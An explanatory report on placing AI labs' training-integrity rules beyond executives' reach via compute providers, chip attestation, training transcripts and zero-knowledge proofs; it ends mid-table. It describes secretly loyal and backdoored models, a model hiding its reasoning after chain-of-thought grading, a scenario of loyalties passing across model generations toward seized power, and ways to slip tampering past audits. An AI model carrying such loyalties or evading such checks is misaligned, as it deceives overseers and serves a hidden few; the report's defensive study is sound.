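# Enforcing an AI lab's training rules through compute providers, chip attestation and outside record-keepers

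## What training-integrity rules are and why a lab's leaders can switch them off

A training-integrity rule specifies which data, code and objectives are approved for training an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and who must sign off before any of them changes. A training control is the mechanism that enforces such a rule, such as a compulsory second reviewer or software that blocks an unapproved job. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, can adopt both for themselves. But lab leadership, meaning the executives who can instruct staff, sign contracts and replace the people who operate the controls, can usually suspend a rule as easily as adopt it. The idea is therefore to place part of the enforcement outside the lab, with the company that rents it computing power, the maker of its chips, a group of people who hold cryptographic keys, or an independent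 keeper of its records.

### Where rules attach in the making of a model

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to any input. Training adjusts these weights. In pre-training, the lab runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet, and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next piece of text. This occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour with smaller and more selective material. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In reinforcement learning, a scoring system rates the model's answers, and the lab adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Throughout training, the lab saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a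 fault or start a different line of training from an earlier point. Finally, it picks a checkpoint, tests it and deploys it, either to the public or to its own staff.

Training-integrity rules can apply as early as data approval. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, calls for storage that nobody can overwrite, sign-off by several people before a dataset changes, and a log of every filter the lab applies. It also calls for labeling each machine-written training sample with the name of the model that produced it, because a model can pass hidden traits to a closely related model through text that looks harmless.

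Code review covers the programs that select data, compute scores and update weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought of how a small group might use AI to seize power, proposes that several people review all code used in model development and that separate teams run separate stages of development. A lab can break rules on this part of the process by accident, so even one that wants to follow them needs a way to check whether it has. OpenAI disclosed that in some reinforcement learning for recent models it had accidentally scored the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Scoring that text is risky because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading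 CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

A rule can also apply when someone launches a job, which is a single piece of work sent to the computing cluster. The scheduling software could be set to start a training job only if its code, data and starting checkpoint have all been approved, and to record in a job log who started each job, when, on which chips, and with what code, data and weights.

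Access to the weights needs its own rule because an attacker doesn't have to tamper with the official training run. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model swap, in which someone trains a poisoned version separately and replaces the legitimate file with it. Their rule for release is partly meant to prevent this. Several people would have to authorise a deployment, an independent check would confirm that the deployed model matches an authorised checkpoint, and a log would record who approved it and which tests they relied on.

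### The harm: secret loyalties

Training-integrity rules have many uses, from catching bugs to keeping out spies, but the main reason to enforce them against a lab's own leaders is the danger of secret loyalties. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to advance the interests of a particular person or group. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* lists a hostile state and an executive at an AI company among the possible beneficiaries. Under its definition, operators, auditors and users do not know about the loyalty. A bias that the lab publishes in its description of the model's intended behaviour is therefore not a secret loyalty, and it is open to criticism and market pressure.

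Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three grades of subversion. A systematic political slant is the easiest to catch, because evaluators can ask the model about politics many times. A basic backdoor stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase or signs that the model is working on government software, and then causes harmful behavior such as writing insecure code. Basic backdoors are already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one in models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model works out how to serve its hidden principal in each new situation. Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness and agency for this but might soon acquire them.

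Insiders can plant any of these much more easily than outsiders can. An outsider can post poisoned text on the public internet but cannot control whether it gets through the lab's filters or has the desired effect. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so tampering with it usually requires inside access, and someone with that access can read the filtering code and write material to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that labs vet post-training data less strictly than pre-training data.

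Early evidence suggests that testing a finished model is a poor substitute for rules on how it is trained. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports small-scale experiments with open models in which auditors who could only converse with a model mostly missed a planted loyalty, whereas inspection of the training data exposed it. Data inspection can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne point to an attack called Phantom Transfer, against which an AI reviewer failed to filter out the poisoned samples even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked. A good record of the training data gives an investigator far more to work with than the model alone, but it doesn't guarantee that tampering will be found, so there is still a reason to control who can add data.

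The larger fear is that one generation of models could pass a secret loyalty to the next. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive has AI systems do the work of engineers and orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on, until models secretly loyal to him run military systems. As of April 2025, Forethought considered it very difficult to insert a loyalty secretly, because it took a lot of technical work and colleagues would notice. Automating the engineers' work would remove those colleagues. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* therefore dates the catastrophic form of the threat from when AI systems match human experts at AI research. All this is a projection, and the nearest real episode is mild. xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views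 before answering some politically sensitive questions, and xAI called the behaviour unintended.

### Why executives are a special case

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders at all levels moderately likely. They note that junior engineers have more direct contact with data and weights than any chief executive. But the usual defences against insiders are weakest against executives, who often have authority to override security controls, can present unusual access as a business need, and may influence the internal reviews that would otherwise catch them. Forethought similarly argues that a chief executive could demand unmonitored access to the most capable models by claiming that monitoring slows him down or creates legal liability, and that employees would find it hard to refuse.

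These pretexts are plausible because many training controls do reduce productivity, as both works concede. A leader's bad-faith waiver request may look just like the requests that busy teams make every week.

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and the Volkswagen emissions fraud as precedents. Theranos and Enron show that a company's leaders can deceive outsiders for years. Volkswagen is a closer parallel because its cars ran software that behaved differently in tests than on the road. None of the three cases involved an AI lab or a training control, so they support the general worry about unaccountable power but give little indication of how often a lab's leaders would switch off training rules.

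The labs' own documents are more direct evidence of who has the last word. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members and chair, makes all final decisions, and can decide without the group. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach. The framework mostly covers whether to deploy a model and with what safeguards, not who may alter a training dataset, but a training control operated by the same staff under the same chief executive would probably be no harder to overrule.

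Leaders can also reorganise the teams that assess risk. In July 2026 OpenAI broke up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and there may have been good reasons for the change. Labs can rewrite their rules too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its set of safety commitments, reached version 3.4 in July 2026, less than three years after the first version. The largest revision came in February. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* said that candour about constraints was better on balance than commitments a company would not keep, but raised the concern that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

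A board of directors oversees management. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, whose remit covers the whole of OpenAI according to the OpenAI Foundation, can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse its decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model. This oversight is a real check on releases but a weaker one on training, because the committee knows about releases in advance but will learn of a few hundred extra documents in a post-training dataset only if someone inside reports them.

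Ordinary insider security offers little reassurance for now, because an executive with override authority can get around it more easily than other insiders can. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

Forethought holds that internal rules can still help. Many people who would abuse an opportunity that fell to them would not spend years planning to create one, so a rule that a determined leader could remove may still prevent most attempts. Removing a rule also attracts notice, especially if it placed little burden on the lab and the lab had argued for it in public. But the safeguards that Forethought says a leader could not remove alone, such as technically enforced terms of service and government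 oversight, all depend on someone outside the leader's chain of command.

### Outside parties and their tools

A compute provider, which runs data centres and rents out their capacity, could refuse to run unapproved jobs, or at least record them. A chipmaker could build checks into the hardware. Keyholders could each hold a share of a cryptographic key under a threshold scheme, in which an action needs the consent of any *t* of *n* holders, such as three of five. A log custodian could store the lab's job logs where the lab cannot edit them. Four technologies recur in proposals for all of these roles.

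A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and with a well-designed hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the first. Forethought suggests hashing a model's weights immediately after training and keeping the result in several safe places, so that anyone can later confirm that the file has not changed. Banerjee and Aarne observe that the method is much harder to use during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed value to compare against. A matching hash shows only that the weights have not changed since the first hash, so a model with a loyalty planted before then will pass every later check.

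A digital signature ties a file or message to the holder of a key. Only the signer's private key, which is kept secret, can produce the signature, but anyone can use the matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that the file or message has not changed since it was signed. A lab could require a signature on each approved checkpoint. The protection this gives depends on who holds the private key, because an executive who can order an employee to sign effectively controls the key.

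Remote attestation moves the signing into hardware. In a typical design, the chipmaker gives each device a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. The device hashes the software it loads and signs the result. A remote party then checks the signature against the chipmaker's records and the hashes against a list of approved programs. Every later check depends on that key, known as the root of trust, and on the company that issued it. Attestation identifies the device and the software, but it doesn't establish whether the software is well designed or whether the data it receives is what the lab claims.

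A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor. It is designed to prevent the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents, even with full administrative rights. Confidential computing combines it with attestation. How well current hardware does this for AI training has to be measured, but the purpose of the design creates a problem regardless of performance.

Engineers developed confidential computing to protect a customer from the operator of the machine. For example, a hospital may want to analyse patient records on rented servers without trusting the cloud company's staff. The hospital chooses the software, receives the attestation, and releases its data only if the attestation matches that software. With training-integrity rules, the customer is the lab, and the rules are meant to constrain the lab's leaders. Ordinary use of the technology would let those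 leaders choose any training program and hide the run from the provider. To constrain them, people outside the lab must decide which programs are approved and receive the attestation. Whoever receives it must also be able to withhold something if the check fails, such as a decryption key or the computing power itself. A lab that owns its data centre is both customer and operator, and it also has physical possession of the chips.

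### Four questions for any outside control

Whichever party holds the control, its value against lab leadership depends on the answers to four questions:

- Can the outside party see the violation? A provider may know that a job ran on a thousand chips for six hours and have no idea what was in the data.
- Can it stop the violation, or only report it? A log custodian can raise an alarm afterwards. A keyholder whose share the lab needs in order to open a checkpoint can say no beforehand.
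- Who can turn the control off? The answer has to include quiet and lawful routes, such as ending a contract, replacing a keyholder, or giving the provider a new instruction as its paying customer.
- What can lab leadership do beyond the control's reach? It might use its own computers or a second provider, or keep a run below the compute threshold, the amount of computation at which a legal or contractual duty begins.

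One simple measure is for the lab to deposit the hash of a finished model with an outside custodian. If the custodian could also measure the model in service, it would be able to detect and report a later swap of the weights, but it could not prevent the swap or detect anything that happened before the deposit. The lab's leaders could end the arrangement by no longer sending hashes or by cutting off the custodian's access, though the custodian would notice. The custodian would also have no record of a second model that the lab trained elsewhere and never declared.

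## Design studies: proving from records what a training run did

A deposited hash identifies a finished model but doesn't show how the lab made it. To check that, an outsider needs a training transcript, which records the data, code, settings and checkpoints needed to check or partly repeat the training run. The lab writes the transcript, so the outsider also needs a way to detect a forgery. Research on this problem is mostly designs on paper and experiments with models far smaller than a frontier lab's.

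### Snapshots, transcripts and a chip registry

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a design that covers the process from chip manufacture to the inspector's visit. (Chinchilla was a large language model from DeepMind.) He calls the organisation that trains models the prover and the one that checks on it the verifier. The rules being checked might cap the computation in a run, forbid certain training data, or require approval for a risky kind of training.

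A large model's weights do not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a piece of them, called a shard. At random moments the chip's firmware (its low-level software) briefly halts the chip, copies the shard to the prover's storage and computes a hash of the copy. The chip then either keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The timing must be random because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

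In the data centre, the prover keeps a training transcript for every run. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the prover must produce the transcript of the run that produced the hashed shard. A shard contains millions or billions of values, which depend on the data, the settings and the random seed (a number that fixes the run's random choices). It should be very hard to find a different, innocent-looking run that ends in the same values, though Shavit presents this as plausible, not proven. To protect trade secrets, the prover at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The two sides later check the full version on a cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection.

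Inspectors can draw a fair sample of chips only if they know how many the prover owns. Shavit therefore wants an international consortium to track each chip from the factory to its buyer and keep a directory of owners. He thought this feasible because, in 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips advanced enough for efficient training. Inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips, compare serial numbers with the directory, read the logged hashes and look for signs of tampering. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation, but most ways of doing so leave damage that is nearly impossible to hide and that inspectors could find on a visit.

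If a fraction *q* of the prover's chips hold a snapshot from a forbidden run, the chance that *s* random inspections all miss it is (1 − *q*)^*s*. In one of Shavit's examples, an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips uses nearly 4% of them for 30 days to complete a run of about 10^25 floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 771 inspections a year give a 90% chance of catching the run. A smaller run occupies fewer chips, so finding it takes many more inspections.

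Shavit describes this as a high-level design with open problems, the largest of which is the transcript check. He defines what a satisfactory check would have to do but leaves finding one to others. He also accepts that some chips will escape monitoring. Hundreds of thousands of older chips lack the necessary security features. Newer ones also do other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, owners would have to be allowed to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the rest.

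### What changes when the prover is a lab's leadership

Shavit designed his framework for governments, either to regulate companies on their own territory or to check one another's compliance with a treaty. His precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A regulator can impose civil and criminal penalties, and a treaty partner can stop complying in turn. A private organisation that inspects a lab under contract can do neither. Shavit calls his framework non-coercive because it needs the prover's continuing consent, and he treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. A private inspector could treat refusal the same way, but the lab's leaders could end the contract and give a commercial reason.

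Shavit's assumption about motive does apply to secret loyalties. His prover is a "covert adversary", one who breaks a rule only if it can still appear compliant. An executive who plants a secret loyalty is in much the same position, because the plan depends on other people continuing to trust the model. Even a moderate chance of detection might deter such an executive.

A bigger difficulty is that Shavit's scheme is designed to catch runs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks, while insiders can tamper most easily in small post-training runs. Shavit explicitly excludes small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing models. Exempting some chips is also more dangerous in this setting, because the leaders who choose which ones to exempt are the people under inspection. And the chipmaker, which writes and signs the logging firmware, might help the prover disable it. Shavit raises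 this danger mainly with powerful states in mind, but a lab that buys very large quantities of chips has some influence over its supplier too.

A lab's leaders are in one way easier to catch than a hostile state, because they would need skilled engineers to forge a convincing transcript, and any of those engineers could report it. This holds at least until AI systems can do the forging.

### Repeating selected stretches of training

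A verifier can test a transcript by repeating the whole run and checking whether it produces the same model, but this takes as much computation as the original training. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes repeating only parts of the run. During training, the prover saves checkpoints at intervals, together with the settings and a list of which data it used in which order. The verifier later picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the recorded training steps from the earlier one, and compares the result with the later one. Checking more pairs gives more confidence but takes more computation.

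Jia and colleagues were addressing other problems. One was a dispute over who owns a model, which the real owner could settle by producing a training record that a thief would lack. Another was training outsourced to untrusted workers, who might return false results. In both cases, the cheat wants credit for work they didn't do, so the method is secure if forging a record takes at least as much work as training. Jia and colleagues argued that it does, because forgers would have to work backwards from the finished model through the training steps, which is at least as laborious as training. Other researchers later constructed false records that passed the original check with less work than training requires.

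A lab's leaders would be better placed than a thief to forge a proof. They have the true record of the run and can alter it, and they might gladly pay for twice the computation to hide a violation. Shavit noted both points when he called for a stronger kind of proof, one that is impractical to forge even for someone who has done the training and has spare computing power.

Random replay is more likely to catch a forgery when more of the run is fabricated. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and the verifier replays *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With 20 replayed segments, a run that is 10% fabricated is caught about 88% of the time. If only one segment in a thousand is fabricated, the chance falls to about 2%. The formula applies only if the prover commits to its checkpoints before learning which segments the verifier will choose.

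Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested such a scheme for scientific research. The scientist records a hash of the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) on a tamper-evident ledger before a random draw determines which segments the verifier repeats. The scheme also looks for anomalies in statistics the scientist records at each training step. Across 2,700 training runs, Nguyen and colleagues tried corrupting the training updates, mislabelling the data, and fabricating parts of the run. The scheme's F1 score, which combines missed cheats and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector, ranged from 0.906 to 0.976 depending on the type of model. The scheme rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

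Most of that accuracy came from replay. None of the statistical detectors caught a cheat who filled fabricated segments with genuine statistics copied from elsewhere. This suggests that an outside custodian who receives only summary figures from a lab has weak evidence that the training happened as described. But the models had only 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, many thousands of times fewer than frontier models have. The experiment also assumed an honest verifier, and Nguyen and colleagues left collusion between trainer and verifier to future work.

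### Rounding errors and the tolerance

Replay is complicated because the chips used for AI training often give different answers to the same calculation. Computers round their results, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A training chip performs huge numbers of additions in parallel, and their order can depend on which part of the chip finishes first. Even if nobody cheats, two repetitions of the same training steps therefore produce increasingly different results.

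The verifier has to allow for this drift. In the scheme of Nguyen and colleagues, the verifier calculates the distance between the recomputed and reported weights, divides it by the distance the weights moved during the segment, and accepts the segment if the ratio is below a threshold. It sets the threshold by repeating segments of its own training run. If the threshold is too strict, honest runs fail, and if it is too loose, small alterations pass. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that more than one checkpoint can fall within the limit, because the test reduces billions of weights to one distance. A small difference may still be harmful, since an attacker may be able to plant a backdoor by changing the weights very slightly.

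A better solution is to remove the drift by making the chips add numbers in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) reports doing this for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 chips. Repeated runs then produced results that were identical to the last bit, so the verifier could require an exact match. Training slowed by 1.6% on text sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), 3.9% at 4,096 and 8.2% at 8,192. Most of the slowdown came from the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to the others.

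These measurements carry more weight than the projections elsewhere in the same work, but a frontier run is more complicated than a run on eight chips. Tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing a large model among chips, requires the chips to combine partial results at every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that, for large messages between chips in the same machine, the available settings for combining results in a fixed order reduced communication bandwidth by 64% to 89%. They propose writing special software to avoid this loss. Different makes of chip also add numbers in different orders, so the verifier needs matching hardware or an exact description of how the lab's chips do arithmetic.

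Faulty hardware would still be a problem even then. Chips occasionally flip a bit without reporting an error, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would happen between 100 and 1,000 times in a training run the size of the one for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. A single such error looks just like deliberate tampering, and nobody yet has a reliable statistical test to separate the two. A verifier who excuses a few mismatches as hardware faults could therefore miss some tampering.

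### Proving which data went in

Proof-of-learning mainly tests whether someone did the work of training, but a training-integrity rule is more often about the data the model learned from. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this second question. It defines a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a prover convince a verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. The procedure has to rule out invented checkpoints that could not have come from the declared data, and prevent the prover from finding a second, innocent dataset that would lead to the same model.

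To detect invented checkpoints, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model briefly performs better on text it has just been trained on. The verifier takes a sample of the data that the prover says it used between two checkpoints and measures the model's prediction error on it. It then subtracts this from the error on comparable text that the prover kept out of training. The difference should jump at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on the sample, then fade. Invented checkpoints don't show this pattern. The test takes little computation because it only requires running the model, not retraining it. With a sample of 1% of the data, Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

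To exclude a second dataset, the protocol doesn't let the prover choose the data order. The prover hashes the whole dataset and uses the result to generate the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the data. Changing a single bit anywhere in the dataset gives a completely different order. The prover can't design a document to push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model reaches that document.

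The experiments used GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. In one simulated attack, the prover joined the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the second run's earlier training. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and a memory test found no trace of the data that supposedly came before it. In another, the prover filled the jump with artificial checkpoints, which failed the memory test.

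Secretly added data was harder to detect. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on undeclared text in one of 18 segments, in one version adding only 5% computer code. The memory test found nothing, because the verifier can test only documents it knows about. But the extra training moved the weights unusually far in that segment, and repeating the segment exposed the mismatch. If the prover instead added a modest amount of data to a few segments, the weights would move less noticeably, and random replay would probably miss those segments. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot detect small additions or inserted backdoors.

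A lab's leaders would be most likely to use this kind of attack. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own training data and the prover cannot commit to that data in advance. The method therefore covers little post-training beyond ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset. Even then, the verifier needs to see the lab's data, code and weights, and the lab has understandable reasons to refuse.

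### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. A lab could use one to prove that it ran a particular procedure on particular data and got particular weights, while keeping all three secret. The lab's leaders could then no longer refuse an audit by saying it would expose trade secrets.

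Proving what a training run did has so far taken too much computation to be practical. Earlier systems converted the model's arithmetic into whole-number calculations suited to cryptography, so they proved something slightly different from what the chips had computed. They also covered only small pieces of work. One of the largest proofs covered a single fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion parameters. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, a 2025 report by Baker, Kulp and others put the overhead for training at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre's team believes it can reduce the burden on the trainer to between 2% and 10%.

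Their proposal checks only samples, which saves most of the cost. Before training, the lab publishes a commitment to its training specification, dataset and initial weights. The commitment is a hash built from a Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each piece of data, then repeatedly hashes the results together in pairs until one hash remains. The lab can later prove that a piece belonged to the original without showing the others. During training, the lab publishes further commitments to the results of intermediate calculations. Meanwhile, a device on the network cables, preferably one that the auditor installs and owns, hashes the traffic between machines. This gives the auditor evidence that doesn't come from the lab, and discourages the lab from inventing a consistent record of a run that never happened.

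The auditor then challenges the lab in three ways:

- A genesis proof comes first. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset, and the lab performs one complete training step on them from the initial weights. This ties the published commitment to a program that really runs on the lab's machines.
- In-training step proofs follow throughout the run. The auditor chooses steps and individual values to check, but reveals the choice only after the lab's commitments are final. The lab repeats the calculation and proves that the values are consistent with what it published.
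- Ex-ante attestations are promises that the lab makes before training and that every step proof must respect. They might limit total computation, exclude reinforcement learning, or cap the share of the data that a public classifier flags.

The architecture, data, weights and intermediate values stay secret. The auditor learns the length of the run, the approximate size of the model, the positions sampled and whether the proofs passed.

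Nobody has built this system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They project that the system would cost the trainer $2–10 million on a $100 million run of Llama 3.1 405B's size, and that a typical set of challenges would add roughly $326,000. Of these figures, they have measured mainly the overhead of reproducible arithmetic, and only on the much smaller model. They estimate that proving every layer of a single training step would occupy 1,024 chips for about seven hours.

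They also list 13 open problems, some of which could make the plan unworkable. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how each weight should change, for a complete language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. If such a proof is infeasible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Nobody has yet worked out how to reliably match the bytes on the network cables to the numbers in the model. The auditor cannot see traffic between chips inside the same machine. The proposal covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all of their weights for every token. It would need to be extended to cover mixture-of-experts models, which use a few specialised parts at a time, and runs spread over several data centres.

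The proofs also need to be extended to reinforcement learning, which is the most important omission when the concern is a secret loyalty. The lab would have to commit to the random seeds that produced the model's answers and to the system that scored them. If that system is a trained model, its training needs a proof too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where fixed rules can score the answers. Training that shapes a model's attitudes towards people and institutions usually has no such rules.

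Even a finished version would detect corrupt steps only with some probability. If the auditor samples 1,000 training steps and 1% of all steps are corrupt, the chance of missing them all is about 0.004%. But a sample of that size would catch a single corrupt step in a run of 100,000 only about 1% of the time. An executive who wanted to add a few hundred undeclared documents could confine them to a few steps, if a backdoor can take hold that quickly.

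### Layered verification

Because each method has such gaps, some recent proposals combine several. The report by Baker and others sets out six layers of verification for international agreements on AI development and deployment. Other 2025 proposals would build checks into new hardware, such as a component that monitors a chip's memory or a network card with a verification chip attached. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who have a competing proposal, expect such hardware to take six to ten years, which is their main argument for using existing chips.

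Their own scheme is layered on a smaller scale. It combines a network device, which cannot see calculations inside a machine; the lab's commitments, which could be consistent and still fictitious; and random sampling, which misses rare deviations. A forger would have to get past all three at once. But layers help against a lab's leaders only if different people control them. An executive who can replace the staff who run the network device, choose the auditor and decide which chips to declare can weaken every layer with a few management decisions. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not claim to have solved collusion between the trainer and whoever holds the network device's secret key.

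### A correct record can still be incomplete

A valid transcript shows that the declared run happened as declared, but not whether the lab also trained something else. Nguyen and colleagues' scheme deliberately lets scientists experiment off the ledger and record only the runs they want verified. The methods of Jia and colleagues and of Choi and colleagues also start from a record that the prover chooses to submit. A network device can monitor only the cluster it is attached to. Shavit's proposal comes closest to proving that no other run took place, by storing snapshots on the chips and listing the chips in a registry, but it works only for registered chips that are not exempt.

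For models that a lab releases, a more modest requirement might be enough. An outside party could insist that every deployed model match the last checkpoint of a verified transcript, and that the chain of transcripts go back to randomly generated initial weights. Shavit suggests the second condition so that a prover can't declare an already trained model as its starting point. Replacing the approved model with a secretly trained one would then produce a mismatch, if someone outside the lab can measure which model is in service. The requirement would not cover a model that executives keep for their own use.

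An undeclared run can also affect an approved one by producing some of its training data. A lab's leaders could secretly train a model with a hidden loyalty, have it write thousands of harmless-looking documents, and submit them for approval as synthetic data. If the loyalty passed to the new model through that text, the declared dataset would still match its hash, every replayed segment would match the training records, and the zero-knowledge proofs would pass. A classifier might miss the documents, as the AI reviewer did in the Phantom Transfer attack. Verification would still establish exactly which documents the model learned from, so investigators could re-examine them years later with better methods, as long as someone outside the lab held a copy that its leaders could not delete.

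## Technical analysis: what a compute provider can see and stop

Most of the methods described so far start from records that the lab itself writes. A compute provider has its own records, because it owns the machines, bills for their use and maintains them. It can also cut off the lab's access to the machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains how governments could use this position to enforce rules on advanced AI, and much of its technical analysis also applies to a lab's internal rules.

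### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a compute provider. As a securer, it protects models and data from theft with building guards, up-to-date firmware and firewalls. As a record keeper, it stores information on who used how much computing power, which investigators can consult after an incident. As a verifier, it checks what customers tell it, for example by testing whether a job declared as deployment is really training. As an enforcer, it restricts computing power for customers who break the rules.

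In this proposal the provider works on behalf of a regulator, and the lab is a single customer. The provider's roles are security, record-keeping, verification and enforcement, and some are more useful than others against the lab's own leaders. Security measures keep strangers out of the lab's account but don't restrain the people who administer it. Records are more useful because the provider holds the billing and access data outside the lab, where the lab's executives cannot edit them. The usefulness of verification and enforcement depends on how much the provider can see and how precisely it can act.

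### Know-your-customer rules

Governments have taken customer identification further than any other part of this programme. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) borrowed the idea from banks, which are legally required to establish who their clients are. Compute providers would identify customers whose use exceeded a compute threshold, keep records on them, and report any that matched high-risk profiles set by the government. They could measure use in chip-hours, which they already count for billing. Egan and Heim argued that this is more flexible than controlling chip sales, because a provider can withdraw rented capacity at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

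The US government took up a narrower version on 29 January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would require American providers to identify their foreign customers. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists audits, red-flag notices and reports on foreign customers' training of large models among the duties. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* gives the legal basis as a 2021 executive order on cyber attacks and parts of Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. The government rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025.

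Congress has since focused on Chinese customers who rent chips they are not allowed to buy. On 12 January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, and the bill then still needed the Senate's approval. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Department of Commerce does not treat cloud computing as an export, and that the bill would let the department regulate remote access to controlled chips. In June, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026), it would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

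None of these measures would have a provider check whether an American lab follows its own training rules. Heim and colleagues proposed extending identification to domestic developers, but a provider already knows who its largest customers are, and the company's name doesn't reveal which executive ordered a job. Identification would be more useful against an executive who rents computers elsewhere through a shell company. For large customers, Heim and colleagues suggest the enhanced checks that banks use to find out who ultimately owns a client. A second account would escape those checks if it stayed below the threshold.

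### What the provider sees in ordinary operation

Heim and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024. They found that providers already collect most of the data needed to estimate a job's type and size, but not its contents.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider normally have it? | Can the customer falsify or disguise it? |
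|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, times of access | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power consumption, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | At some providers | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
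| Contents of the job | Code, data, training settings | No | The provider needs the customer's cooperation to check them |

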